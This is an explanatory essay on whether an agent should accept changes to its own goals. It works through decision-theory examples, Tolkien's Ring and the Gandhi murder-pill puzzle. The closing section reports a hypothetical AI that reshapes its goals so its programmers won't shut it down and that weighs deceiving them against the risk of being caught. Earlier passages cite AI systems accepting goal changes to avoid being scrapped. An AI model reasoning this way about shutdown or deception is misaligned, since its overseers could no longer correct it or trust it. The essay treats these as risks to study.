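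With more than two selves, all of them can lose. Suppose the smoker from the earlier example smokes for three days, because on each day smoking is worth 1. Counting only the pleasures and harms still to come, the first day's self values the three days of smoking at 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The second day's self values them at −3 and the third day's at −5, because they have already had some of the pleasure but still face all of the harm. Each self would value three days without smoking at 0.

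In *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, Shefrin (2025) reports a result for *hyperbolic* discounting, in which the weight on the future falls steeply at first and then more slowly. For anyone who discounts this way, some other plan is better than the consistent plan by the standards of every self. Caliendo and Findley find that following the first self's preferred plan may leave all the selves better off than the outcome of their conflict, once the number of selves passes a threshold that can be as low as three.

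### How an artefact differs from a temptation

Thoma's example of temptation is a coffee break. Beforehand, she would most like to watch one episode of a television series, then none, then two. After one episode, she would rather watch a second. After the break, her original ranking returns. If she is sophisticated, she watches nothing, although at every moment she prefers one episode to none. The ruler's refusal has the same structure, because the ruler settles for modest aid even though both her earlier and later selves prefer compromise.

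Unlike the viewer's old ranking, however, the ruler's does not come back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how people who repeatedly give in to temptation do things that they planned against and soon regret. The philosopher Michael Bratman treats this regret as a reason to stick to the plan. He thinks that rational planners take seriously how they will see matters at the end and so, other things equal, avoid changes of plan that they will regret. This gives the ruler no reason to stick to her plan. If she accepts the artefact intending to send relief and then switches to conquest, she will look back on the switch with satisfaction, whereas she would have regretted keeping to relief.

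Regret also helps bystanders decide which self to side with. Schelling observes that when a drinker has asked friends to keep him from driving home, they usually feel obliged to the sober self, who will want an explanation tomorrow. Ahab's crew hold him down for the hot iron, and afterwards he bears them no grudge. Schelling came to wonder how much such gratitude proves, since the man who gives thanks is no longer facing the iron. But anyone who restrained the ruler's later self could not expect even gratitude.

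Schelling also notes that a compulsory waiting period protects people from impulses that fade before it ends, but the ruler's new goals would outlast any delay. Schelling mentions a suggestion by the social theorist Jon Elster that typically only one of the two selves plans ahead, while the other is absorbed in the moment. Someone who puts the alarm clock across the room has a half-asleep opponent, whereas the ruler's opponent would reason as well as she does, remember everything she arranged, and have the artefact.

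Backward induction still applies despite all of these differences, because it depends on what the later self will choose, not on how long its preferences last. Both selves can also still lose, but only if they share some goals. If the later self's goals were the exact opposite of the ruler's, no outcome could be better than refusal for both of them. The result that Shefrin reports doesn't apply directly, since it is about selves who disagree over timing.

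Only the arguments that rely on the person's recovery fail. These are the arguments from regret and delay, and the idea that a tempted person is merely confused about what she wants. Thoma finds this idea attractive for ordinary temptation, because a brief reversal may be evidence that the viewer never stopped wanting to get her work done. A permanent change provides no such evidence, and an artefact, by definition, changes what its user fundamentally wants.

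### One agent or several

A natural objection is that the ruler is one person. She has a single life and a continuous memory, and when people's preferences change, we normally say that they have changed their minds, not that somebody else has taken over. Thoma calls it implausible to picture a person as a succession of separate agents. That picture is also not always needed to explain reversals. Some people take a smaller reward when it is immediate but wait for a larger one when both are delayed, and the economists Gul and Pesendorfer explain this with preferences that remain consistent over time.

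The argument for refusing still holds if the ruler is a single agent who ranks relief first on Monday and conquest first on Friday, and who acts on Friday's ranking on Friday. The numbers and her decision stay the same. Gul and Pesendorfer propose another explanation of puzzling behaviour, but the ruler's behaviour isn't puzzling, because under the terms of the offer her preferences will change.

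Shefrin argues that the evidence on saving and self-control fits a game between successive selves less well than a model of two mental systems, one deliberate and one impulsive, in conflict at the same moment. His argument counts against the game as a description of how people behave, but much less against using it to work out what a rational agent should do. It also suggests that few real rulers would reason in the sophisticated way.

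The objection is stronger against talk of bargains and betrayals, which require two parties. It also makes it less obvious that the ruler should disregard her later wishes. People usually let their later preferences guide their plans, as the skier does when booking a holiday, and if the later self is simply the ruler herself, she might owe its wishes the same respect. Both the naive and the sophisticated ruler give those wishes no weight, because they judge every outcome by u0. They differ only in what they expect to happen.

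## How much power is worth how much change

The ruler refuses the artefact because she is certain it will make her a conqueror, and because all she loses by refusing is the good she might have done with it. If either fact were different, she could accept it with the same goals and the same reasoning.

### The chance of a change and its size

Suppose she thinks the artefact will change her goals only with probability p. If they stay as they are, she will send relief, worth 100 to her now, and if they change, she will choose conquest, worth −50. Accepting is then worth

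(1 − p) × 100 + p × (−50) = 100 − 150p

Refusing is worth 10 to her, so she should accept the artefact whenever p is below 0.6. At p = 0.5, accepting it is worth 25, more than twice as much as modest aid, even though she has an even chance of becoming someone she would now want to stop.

The probability that the ruler's goals change may depend on how long she uses the artefact. The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Why Celebrimbor Fell but Boromir Conquered* (2025), thinks the Ring would have broken all of Frodo's companions, one by one, given enough time. Suppose the ruler's goals have a 5% chance of changing in each month of use, and a change before the work is done leads to conquest. The chance that they change is 58% within 17 months and just over 60% within 18. She should accept if she can end the famine in 17 months and then give the artefact up.

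A change can also be partial, in which case it matters to the ruler only if it is large enough to alter what she does. If we still assume that u0 and u1 share a scale, we can describe her goals after they have moved a fraction m of the way from u0 to u1 by the function (1 − m)u0 + m·u1. With the numbers in the table, she prefers relief until m reaches two thirds, compromise from there to about 0.82, and conquest beyond that. By her present standards, the outcome is worth 100 in the first range, 40 in the second, which is still better than refusing, and −50 in the third.

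If she could learn to use the artefact without changing, she might do best to wait. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib makes this argument about AI systems that could improve themselves. He thinks such a system has the same reason as people to fear a more capable AI, which is that it may not share their goals. Whether the system improves itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger, and to make an improved system share its goals. It may go ahead if it can't see the danger, or if it has learned to pass its goals on. Salib expects most systems to reach a stage at which they see the danger but can't remove it, and so would rather not improve.

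Salib is less confident than Omohundro that a machine could keep its goals while it gained power. Copying the goals exactly may not be enough. If a machine counts only the paperclips it makes itself, and gives a stronger machine a copy of that goal, the stronger machine will count only its own paperclips and compete with its maker for steel.

### Why more power can make the offer worse

More power cannot justify every risk of change, because the later self will have that power too. If an artefact k times as strong multiplied the value of both relief and conquest by k, accepting would be worth k(100 − 150p). As k grows, the highest acceptable p rises from 0.6 towards two thirds but never exceeds it. At p = 0.7 accepting is worth −5k, so the stronger the artefact, the more reason the ruler has to refuse it.

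Even this is too favourable to power, because good aims often have a limit. Once everyone in the provinces has enough to eat, a stronger artefact can't do much more for them, whereas a conqueror can always go on to the next province. Suppose that with ten times the power, relief is still worth 100 but conquest is worth −500. Accepting is then worth 100 − 600p, and the ruler should refuse unless p is below 0.15. Accepting the stronger artefact would therefore leave the ruler much worse off at the same risk of change that made the weaker one worth accepting.

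A small fault in a goal can become serious when an AI gains power. Salib describes an AI whose task is to dust one room without damaging the furniture. If it isn't very capable, its excessive concern with dust is a nuisance, but a powerful system with the same concern might use up a large share of the world's resources repeatedly checking that it had missed nothing.

Tolkien's most powerful characters face a similar problem, because the people who could do the most good with the Ring could also do the most harm. In a letter on the Tolkien Estate's site, he writes that Elrond or Galadriel would have used the Ring to build an empire, with wholly subservient generals and armies, until they could destroy Sauron by force. Frodo, by contrast, would have needed a long time before he could dominate anyone strong.

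Someone who already has most of what they want has less reason to take the risk. Frodo's servant Sam briefly carries the Ring and has a vision of himself as a hero who turns a desert into a vast garden. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, an essay that treats the Ring as a hostile AI, points out that Sam wants only a small garden, which he can have without the Ring. If modest aid were worth 90 to the ruler instead of 10, she should accept only when p is below about 0.07.

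### When someone worse may take it

In the examples so far, if the power is refused, the ruler still has modest aid and nobody has the artefact. Boromir thinks his choice is different because he expects Sauron to win if his side doesn't use the Ring. He later tells Frodo that true-hearted men would not be corrupted anyway.

Leave aside that second claim and suppose that the artefact is certain to change the ruler. Suppose also that if she refuses, a neighbouring tyrant will take it with probability s, and that she rates what he would do at −80. Refusing is then worth

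(1 − s) × 10 + s × (−80) = 10 − 90s

Accepting is worth −50, so it is the better choice once s exceeds two thirds. She would then be choosing to become a conqueror because she expected a worse one otherwise. If the change in her goals isn't certain either, she should accept when its probability, p, is below 0.6 + 0.6s. For example, if the tyrant has a one in three chance of taking the artefact, she should accept when the chance that her goals will change is below 80%.

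Boromir's argument is therefore sound, but only if several of his estimates are all right. The rival has to be worse than what the ruler would become. If she rated the tyrant's rule at −50, the same as her own conquest, no value of s would justify accepting. Tolkien thought that Gandalf with the Ring would have been far worse than Sauron. If we rate Gandalf's rule at −100 and Sauron's at −80, Gandalf should refuse the Ring even if he is sure that Sauron will get it.

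Taking the artefact also has to keep the rival from getting similar power. In the foreword to the second edition of *The Lord of the Rings*, quoted by Daily Kos in *JRR Tolkien SLAMS the Post War World* (2014), Tolkien imagined that people had used the Ring against Sauron. Saruman, a wizard who wanted the Ring for himself, would have found the knowledge he lacked in Sauron's country and made a Great Ring of his own, and the two sides would have fought. Suppose the ruler accepts, but the tyrant still gets an equal artefact with probability t, which makes the outcome −80. Accepting is then worth −50 − 30t, and s has to exceed 2/3 + t/3. If accepting halves the tyrant's chances, she should accept only when s is above 0.8. If it doesn't reduce them at all, she should never accept.

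There may be other ways to stop the rival. The council first looks for a weapon without the Ring's drawbacks. *LotR Re-read Fellowship II.2 The Council of Elrond* (2009) summarises the exchange: the dwarf Glóin asks about three rings that the elves already have, and Elrond replies that they were not made for such work. The council then decides to destroy the Ring, although Sauron may recover it if the attempt fails. In the ruler's case, failure is worth −80 and success leaves her with modest aid, so on her numbers trying to destroy the artefact is better than using it if the attempt has more than a one in three chance of success.

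The rival may be making the same calculation. Suppose two rulers can each take such an artefact, and each would rate a war between their later selves at −65. Each does better to refuse if the other refuses (10 instead of −50) and to accept if the other accepts (−65 instead of −80). Both could end up with −65 just because each expected the other to accept. Neither would want to break an agreement to refuse if she trusted the other to keep it, unlike the ruler and her later self in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Salib suggests that an arms race of this kind may explain why people keep building more capable AI despite the risks. He thinks AI systems could escape such races more easily than people can, and cites game theory research on how algorithms cooperate.

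An agent that already wants the power can also easily exaggerate s. Saruman urges Gandalf to join the winning side, arguing that its victory is near and that the wise may eventually control it. He promises that there need not be "any real change in our designs, only in our means". In effect he sets s close to 1 and p close to 0, without evidence for either. Gandalf answers that he has heard such speeches before, but only from messengers Sauron sent to deceive the ignorant.

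### The maker as evidence

Gandalf's answer brings in something that the ruler's calculation has left out, which is who is making the offer and why. Suppose she would put p at 0.3 if she had found the artefact in a cave. Accepting would be worth 55, and she should take it. Now suppose that someone made it and is offering it to her, and that he will profit if her goals change. She thinks he would make the offer 90% of the time if the artefact were going to change her and only 20% of the time if it weren't. Given that he has made it, the probability of a change is

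(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

This is above 0.6, so she should refuse. She has learned nothing about how the artefact works. The offer is evidence only because the maker would have been less likely to make it if the artefact were harmless. If he sold artefacts for a fee and didn't care what his customers came to want, his offer would leave p at 0.3.

Devereaux discusses an earlier episode in Tolkien's history of the rings that fits this pattern. Sauron, in disguise, urges the elves to make their lands as fair as the blessed country across the sea. Gil-galad, Galadriel and Elrond want nothing to do with him, although they don't seem to know who he is. Celebrimbor and his fellow smiths accept his help, make rings of power with him, and turn against him only when he has made the One Ring to control the others. Devereaux stresses that Sauron appeals to the smiths' pride in their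 craft and their wish to have the bliss of the other country without going there. Celebrimbor judged the offer by how well it suited what he wanted. That was poor evidence that the rings were safe, because anyone trying to control the smiths would make an offer that suited them.

A maker can also mislead people about how much power they will get. In his letter, Tolkien says that the Ring fills minds with visions of supreme power, and he calls this part of its "essential deceit". If Frodo had claimed the Ring and then faced Sauron, Sauron would not have feared it, because it was his own and under his will. A bearer who trusted those visions would overestimate relief as well as underestimate p. Sam suspects that the promise of a great garden is a trick, and he doesn't need to know how the trick works to act on his suspicion.

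### A fifth of an old man's goodness

These considerations conflict in *The Tale of Gandhi and the Devil*, a short story that Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner wrote for a contest on the Effective Altruism Forum. The devil offers an old teacher called Mahatma a trillion dollars for 20% of his goodness. The deal looks excellent by Mahatma's present goals. He works out that the money could fight terrible diseases and support the poorest people, with plenty left over. He is also near the end of his life and doubts that losing a fifth of his goodness would make him actively evil.

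The buyer is the devil, which is a strong reason for suspicion, and Mahatma at first decides that he can't accept. The devil tells him he must answer according to his honest moral assessment or lose his soul. Mahatma asks whether the money is cursed, whether any evil will come of receiving it, and whether the devil will then leave him alone. The devil truthfully answers that the money is harmless and that he will leave once they have no more business, and Mahatma accepts. But the devil can still make further offers, and the danger is in what Mahatma will agree to next.

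The devil immediately offers 100 million dollars more for a second fifth of Mahatma's goodness, but this time five random people will also become mass murderers. Mahatma estimates that they will kill about 50 people, weighs this against the lives the money could save, and finds that he wants to accept. He isn't sure he would have wanted to before he gave up the first fifth. The price of a fifth of his goodness has fallen by a factor of ten thousand, and the deal now harms other people as well. He expects to be offered still worse deals and to want those too, so before accepting this one he asks a student to hold him to a limit. When the devil offers ten million dollars and a yacht in return for ten more murderers, Mahatma is tempted, but the student shakes their head and he refuses.

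It is hard to say whether he should have accepted the first offer. If he counts only lives, he probably comes out far ahead even after the second deal. Unlike the ruler, he can also give the money to students whose goals haven't changed, and he does. But his escape depended on remembering, after two deals, why he should listen to the student. He tells the devil that with less goodness left he might have forgotten. The first deal was good only if he could count on stopping soon afterwards, and he had arranged nothing to ensure that when he took it.

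### A hundred small pills

The story takes its idea from Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, where Gandhi accepts a million dollars for a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Alexander then repeats the offer. The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills, because he is sure he would still be a pacifist with 95% of his reluctance. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% left, and 90% doesn't seem so bad to him. If every Gandhi can accept a successor 5% less reluctant to murder than himself, they keep taking pills until one of them is killing people in the streets of Delhi. Turning down the first million would also seem odd, because the first pill would hardly affect him.

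A simple model shows how many pills he should take. Suppose there are 100 pills, and that the money for each is worth 1 to every version of Gandhi. Each version also dislikes ending up with goals different from its own, and if the final Gandhi is d pills further along, the difference costs it 0.12d². The first Gandhi therefore values stopping after n pills at

n − 0.12n²

This is highest at n = 4, where it comes to 4 − 1.92 = 2.08. Stopping at 3 is worth 1.92 and stopping at 5 is worth 2.

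A naive Gandhi takes four pills and intends to stop. But after four pills he measures change from his new goals, so four more are worth 2.08 to him. The same is true at eight pills and at every later stop, until he has taken all 100. The original Gandhi values that outcome at 100 − 1,200 = −1,100. No version of him made a mistake about the next pill, since each gained 0.88 from it by his own standards.

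Sophisticated versions of Gandhi use backward induction. The one who has taken 99 pills will take the last, because a single step is worth 0.88 to him. The one at 98 knows this, so he expects that taking another pill will lead him to 100. Those two steps are worth 2 − 0.48 = 1.52 to him, so he takes it too. The same reasoning applies to every version back to the one at 92, who still gains 8 − 7.68 = 0.32 from moving eight steps. But the one at 91 would end up nine steps away, which is worth 9 − 9.72 = −0.72 to him, so he stops.

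Since anyone who reaches 91 stops there, the versions from 83 to 90 will continue to 91, and the one at 82 will stop. The pattern repeats every nine pills, so the stopping points are 91, 82, 73, 64, 55, 46, 37, 28, 19, 10 and 1. The first Gandhi takes one pill. The next would like a few more, but he foresees that if he takes a second, his later versions will continue to 10, so he refuses it. Stopping at 1 is worth 0.88 to the first Gandhi, which is better than refusing every pill but less than half of what he could get by stopping at 4.

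Alexander's solution is a *Schelling fence*. A Schelling point, named after Thomas Schelling, is a choice that people can settle on without discussion because it stands out. Alexander proposes using one as a line that all the later selves will defend. A firm fence at 4 would raise the first Gandhi's result from 0.88 to 2.08, a gain of 1.20. The versions at 1, 2 and 3 would willingly go as far as the fence, but the one at 4 would want to cross it. If he does, he expects to end at 10, which is worth 6 − 4.32 = 1.68 to him, so the fence will hold only if the penalty for crossing is greater than that. Alexander suggests that Gandhi swear a solemn oath, or give valuables to a friend who will destroy them if he takes too many pills.

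Some fences hold without a penalty because the agent expects that crossing them would lead much further. Alexander describes playing a computer game late at night, when ten more minutes always seem worth it. He can stop at midnight if he believes that he will otherwise probably play until morning. Similarly, a Gandhi at 4 who expected to slide to 100 would stop voluntarily, because he would value that outcome at about −1,010. This fear is mistaken if his successors are sophisticated, because they would stop at 10. But if nobody knows which pill is the last, backward induction has no starting point, and more than one set of expectations can be self-fulfilling. If every version expects the others to stop at 4, 13, 22 and so on, the Gandhi at 4 has good reason to stop, because the next stop is nine pills away. Stops at 1, 10 and 19 would work equally well. A fence that stands out can help the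 different versions settle on the same stops.

The exact stopping points depend heavily on the chosen numbers. The next table varies only the cost of drift, which was 0.12 until now. The values in brackets are for the first Gandhi.

| Cost of drift | Best stop for the first Gandhi | Where sophisticated selves stop | Where naive selves stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11d² | 5 (2.25) | 0 (0) | 100 (−1,000) |
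| 0.12d² | 4 (2.08) | 1 (0.88) | 100 (−1,100) |
| 0.13d² | 4 (1.92) | 4 (1.92) | 100 (−1,200) |

If the cost were slightly lower, the sophisticated Gandhi would refuse even the first pill, and if it were slightly higher, he could stop exactly where he wants to without a fence. The number of pills matters as much, since at the original cost he would take none if there were 99 pills and four if there were 103. Nobody could measure their own goals precisely enough to rely on such results, so a real person in Gandhi's position would benefit more from a fence than the middle row suggests.

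The disaster for naive selves is much less sensitive to the numbers, but it depends on two features of the model. First, the loss from drift has to rise faster than the drift itself. If each pill's worth of drift subtracted a flat 0.5, the first Gandhi would want all 100 pills and would have no reason to fear what his successors would do. Second, the later versions must measure drift from their own current values. If they still measured it from the original Gandhi's, the one who had taken four pills would see that a fifth lowered the total from 2.08 to 2, and he would stop.

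The model also assumes that every version of the agent calculates perfectly. Of the four imperfections that Tětek and colleagues examined, only one, sometimes choosing the wrong action, can do increasing damage as an agent modifies itself. An agent that accepts choices up to ε worse than the best one can lose as much as ε/γ^(t−1) by step t, up to the whole value of its future, where γ is the weight it gives each step relative to the one before. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45, and it reaches the maximum of 10 by step 67. Because the agent discounts the future, it counts serious harm in the distant future as a tiny loss today, and after changing itself it may no longer want to repair that harm. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every such agent to do so badly.

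## Cases in which changing a goal serves that goal

In the offers considered so far, the agent had to decide whether gaining power or money was worth a change of goals. Sometimes the change itself brings the benefit, usually because other people can see what an agent wants and treat it accordingly. The agent can then better achieve its current goals by adopting different ones.

Omohundro and Bostrom both argue that agents have a reason to preserve their goals, but they also list exceptions. Omohundro gives three in his talk, and traces them all to the fact that a utility function is physically stored. First, an agent's goal might be about the stored function itself. For example, an agent that wants its stored function to have the value zero for as long as possible does best by rewriting it. Second, a function might take up so much storage that the agent would gain by deleting parts it doesn't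 expect to use. Third, an agent might give itself a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms it, and reveal this to its opponents to deter them, an idea Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman.

Bostrom lists four exceptions. Two of them, an agent's preferences about its own goals and the resources needed to store those goals, roughly match Omohundro's first two. The third is social signalling, which includes Shulman's deterrent, although Bostrom's own example is a promise. The fourth is that others may have preferences about an agent's goals, which gives the agent a reason to change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.

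Storage is the simplest case because nobody else is involved. Suppose that storing one clause of a goal uses resources that could otherwise add 1 unit of value by the standard of the whole goal, and that the clause has a 1% chance of ever making a difference, in which case it adds 50 units. Keeping the clause adds 0.5 units on average, less than the 1 unit given up, so the agent serves its whole goal better by deleting it.

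In a footnote, Bostrom describes a case in which a change of goals is unnecessary. Evidential decision theory judges an act partly by what it indicates about the rest of the world. An agent that follows it might become altruistic towards similar agents elsewhere, because its own change would be evidence that they had changed too. Bostrom points out that the agent could get the same result by acting, each time, as if it were altruistic. So changing its goals helps an agent achieve its current ones only where acting as if it had the new goals would not be enough.

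### Resisting threats

Suppose a bandit chief threatens to burn the ruler's granaries unless she hands over some of her grain. By her present goals, handing over the grain would be a loss of 30 and losing the granaries would be a loss of 200. She will give in, and the bandit makes the threat because he knows she will. Announcing beforehand that she will never give in doesn't help, since he can work out what she will prefer when the time comes.

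Now suppose she comes to want never to give in, so strongly that she would rather lose the granaries, and others can see this. A bandit who knows this gains nothing by threatening her. Someone may still threaten her by mistake, with probability e, in which case she refuses and loses 200. Her expected loss goes from 30 to 200e, which is lower when e is below 0.15. If e is 0.05, she loses 10 on average instead of 30, but if e is 0.2, she loses 40 on average and would have done better not to change.

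This works only if other people know about the change. A bandit who hasn't noticed it will threaten her as before, and she will then lose 200 instead of 30. If he makes the threat whenever he hasn't heard about the change, it lowers her expected loss only if he is more than 85% likely to have heard. The change must also come before he acts. If he has already sent men with orders to burn the granaries unless she pays, and can't call them back, the change makes her lose 170 more than she would have by paying.

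The change must also last. If the ruler returned to her old goals when the threat arrived, she would pay, and the bandit would foresee that. In *Preference's Progress*, Duncan MacIntosh (1991) raises this difficulty for David Gauthier's proposal that agents adopt a disposition to cooperate while their preferences stay the same. Once the disposition has influenced the other party, the agents' unchanged preferences favour dropping it. By contrast, the ruler would judge a return to her old goals by her new ones, and she would not want to return because doing so would lead her to pay. The goal-preservation argument therefore gives her a reason to keep the new goal as soon as she has it.

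Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that in such cases an agent cannot serve its old goal equally well by keeping it and only acting as if it had the new one, because the useful behaviour includes changing the goal. They imagine a villain who can scan an agent's utility function and will destroy everything the agent values unless the function changes.

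They also point out that blackmail is hard to define. Suppose two people must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. Someone who visibly couldn't bear to receive less than $80 would probably get it, but if both were like that, neither would get anything. Demanding $80 looks close to blackmail, but asking for $50 doesn't, and neither does a barista's refusal to hand over a coffee until the customer pays. A ruler who came to hate giving in to any demand would be safe from bandits but might be unable to buy grain or pay an ally.

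### Becoming a trustworthy partner

In Hume's example, a farmer whose crop ripens first gets no help with the harvest because his neighbour knows he won't return it. Suppose each farmer gains 10 from being helped and loses 4 by helping. If the first farmer comes to care more about keeping his word than about avoiding work, and his neighbour can see this, the neighbour will help him and he will help in return. By his original standards, he then gains 6 instead of nothing. He would gain 10 by those standards if he took the help and gave none, but nobody who can see that he wants to do this will help him.

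Bostrom's example of social signalling works the same way. An agent makes honouring its earlier commitments a final goal, and lets others verify this. Unlike the ruler, who hopes never to act on her new stubbornness, the farmer expects to keep his promise and accept the loss.

An agent can sometimes earn trust through a good reputation, without changing its goals. Miller and colleagues doubt that reputation is always enough, because an agent may gain more from one betrayal than it loses by ruining its reputation. They add that an agent able to edit its own goals has less to lose from a bad reputation, since it can break a promise and then make itself honest to win over its next partner. Others would therefore trust its reputation less. They might even take its failure to make itself honest as a sign that it meant to cheat.

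Being unable to lie can also hurt an agent. Miller and colleagues describe the defender of a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if he knows it is strong, destroy it if he knows it is weak, and only raid the fields if he is unsure. If the attacker knows the defender can lie, he won't believe anything the defender says, so he will always raid. A defender who can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker will infer from silence that it is weak. If the defender would lose 10 from a raid and 100 from destruction, he loses an average of 50 if he can't lie, compared with 10 if he can. He should become incapable of lying only if he would lose less than 20 from destruction.

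### Changing for payment or for mercy

Sometimes other people care directly about what an agent wants. In his 2013 article, Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would rather keep some of its original goals than be destroyed. A criminal system might accept law-abiding goals to avoid prison. His chess robot, which normally resists being made to like checkers, would have reason to accept the change if its owner would otherwise scrap it, because its present goal is better served by playing chess four days a week than by never playing again.

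In an example from MacIntosh's *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993), you want as many of my marbles as you can get. I am tired of guarding them, so I offer you five if you come to want exactly five, and none otherwise. MacIntosh thinks you should accept and change your preference, because five marbles are better than none by the preference you have now.

MacIntosh then changes the offer so that you get five marbles only if you come to hate marbles, which means they will be forced on you when you would rather have none. He still thinks it rational to accept, because you choose by the preferences you have at the time, and accepting satisfies those better. He argues that a preference can be satisfied after you stop having it, since people take out life insurance so that their families will be secure after they die, when they will no longer want anything. Gandhi's refusal of the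 pill relies on the same standard, under which neither his later contentment nor your later disgust is a reason to choose differently.

An agent that will change its goals to avoid harm is an obvious target for threats. Miller and colleagues' villain has reason to make his demand only because he expects the agent to comply. An agent that expects such threats might do well to change its goals once, in advance, so that it will refuse any later change under threat.

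An agent can also change its goal to exploit its enemies' wish to hurt it. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and knows it will meet hostile agents. It visibly changes itself to hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to torment it, which increases the total number of paperclips.

### Exchanging goals

In a comment on *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (erratio, 2010), the LessWrong user Mestroyer describes two people who would want to trade goals. Alex paints well but cares only about how much good music people compose, while Beth composes well but cares only about how many good paintings people make.

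Suppose each can produce ten good works a year in the art they are good at and two in the other.

| | Beth composes | Beth paints |
|---|---|---|
| Alex paints | 10 pieces of music, 10 paintings | No music, 12 paintings |
| Alex composes | 12 pieces of music, no paintings | 2 pieces of music, 2 paintings |

Suppose Alex wants there to be more musical works and Beth wants there to be more paintings. If they keep these goals, Alex composes and Beth paints, and they produce two works of each kind. If they exchange goals, Alex paints and Beth composes, and they produce ten of each. The exchange therefore serves each person's original goal better than keeping it would, and serves their new goal equally well.

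They could instead keep their goals and agree to exchange work, but each would be tempted to cheat. If Beth composes as promised, Alex can increase the music from ten pieces to twelve by composing too. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Exchanging goals removes the temptation because each then does the promised work for its own sake.

The exchange has to be simultaneous, or at least enforceable. If Alex changes first, both want paintings, and Beth no longer has any reason to change. Together they will produce twelve paintings and no music, which is the worst possible result by Alex's original goal.

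Agents can also share goals without swapping them completely. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, an agent that wants only paperclips allies with one that wants only thumbtacks, and each now weights the two products equally in its utility function. Both expect to get more of what they originally wanted this way. Then they meet a third agent, which loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because under their shared goals the thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The first agent now hates paperclips, although each change served the goals it had at the time.

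To prevent this, the agent could have made its first change on the condition that it would accept later changes only if they also served its original goal. But its ally might then trust it less, because an agent that still consults its old goal may find a reason to abandon the new one.

### MacIntosh's principle and the charge of bad faith

MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, uses the term "paradoxical choice situations" for cases in which other people respond to an agent's reasons for acting, such as its preferences or intentions. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, generalizes from these cases to the principle that an aim is rational to have only if having no other aim would advance it better. If having a different aim would advance it better, the agent should adopt that aim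 instead.

MacIntosh's main case is the leader of a superpower who expects a nuclear attack and wants as little harm as possible. Her best hope is to sincerely intend to retaliate, because the enemy can see her character and would recognize a bluff. But retaliating would only add victims, so someone with her aim would find it irrational, and MacIntosh holds that nobody can rationally intend to do what they would find irrational. Her aim therefore keeps her from forming the intention that would best serve it. He proposes that she come to want as little harm as possible except for harm inflicted in carrying out a deterrent threat. Her old aim makes it rational to adopt this new one, which would then make it rational to retaliate.

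MacIntosh supports the proposal by arguing that its rivals contradict themselves. Suppose a theory requires the leader always to do what will advance her aim and never to intend anything that goes against it. Suppose also that a hypnotist could give her the desire to retaliate. She should visit the hypnotist because that would make an attack less likely, but she should also stay away because the visit would give her a forbidden intention. MacIntosh says that this can happen with any aim, including obedience to moral law, and that a consistent theory must therefore let the aim change.

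Many philosophers would call such a change bad faith. The leader thinks harm is bad, rather than merely disliking it, and pointless deaths will be as bad after she visits the hypnotist as before. Wanting retaliation would be useful, but that is no evidence that retaliation is worth wanting.

MacIntosh replies that keeping faith with an aim means doing what the aim requires, and here it requires its own replacement. He also separates the reasons why something is good from the reasons to be moved by its goodness. If they were the same, the leader would have to stay devoted to reducing harm and also give up that devotion, since only giving it up would reduce harm. He compares her to a selfish child whose parents give treats and trust to children who have come to care about fairness for its own sake. The child therefore has a selfish reason to become less selfish. If it isn't bad faith to acquire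 good aims for such reasons, he sees no permanent standard that would make it bad faith to lose them in an emergency.

MacIntosh's argument seems stronger for the visit to the hypnotist than for the retaliation. A critic could avoid the contradiction by giving up the ban on forming such intentions. It would then be rational for the leader to visit the hypnotist but irrational for her to retaliate later. MacIntosh regards the charge of "rationally motivated irrationality" as just another way of saying that aims can't change. But a critic who makes this charge still accepts that she should make the change, which is the only decision her present self has to make.

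It is harder to accept his further claim that a fully rational person's desires would change by themselves in such cases, as beliefs change in response to evidence. Evidence for a belief bears on whether the belief is true, but the benefit of having a desire may have nothing to do with what is desired. However, a person who could change their desires with a pill or hypnosis would not need them to change by themselves.

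### A paperclip maker that outgrows its reasons

Miller and colleagues imagine an artificial agent that makes a series of such changes. It begins with below-human intelligence and wants only to make paperclips. When it improves itself to roughly human level, its programmers fear it and consider turning it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it gives half the weight in its utility function to their wishes, and later a third each to paperclips, its programmers' welfare and human flourishing. It also rewrites its code to make these goals easier to read.

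The agent next worries that someone could force it to accept worse goals by threatening many people or many paperclips. It therefore gives itself an enormous aversion to ever giving in to blackmail, and convinces potential blackmailers that the aversion is real.

Eventually the AI becomes powerful enough to impose its will on humanity. It no longer needs anyone's trust, and if it still had its original goal, it would now turn everyone into paperclips. But it doesn't want to, because it still has the new goals that were useful when it was weak. It mainly worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism that will restore the old goal, then erased the memory of doing so. It searches for one and considers destroying itself as a precaution, but decides that the risk is too small to justify that.

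The changes could still have been a good bet for the original goal. Suppose they guarantee the agent's survival, and the agent will divide its eventual resources in proportion to the weights in its utility function. It then expects to devote a third of those resources to paperclips. Without the changes, it would devote all of them to paperclips, but only if it survived. Changing is therefore better for the original goal if the agent's chance of surviving unchanged is below one in three.

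Deception would have served the agent's goal even better, and the agent rejects it only because its programmers would probably have caught it. An agent whose deception was harder to detect, or that expected to become unbeatable very quickly, would not have this reason to change its goal. Miller and colleagues say that their analysis does not weaken the arguments about the risks of such systems.

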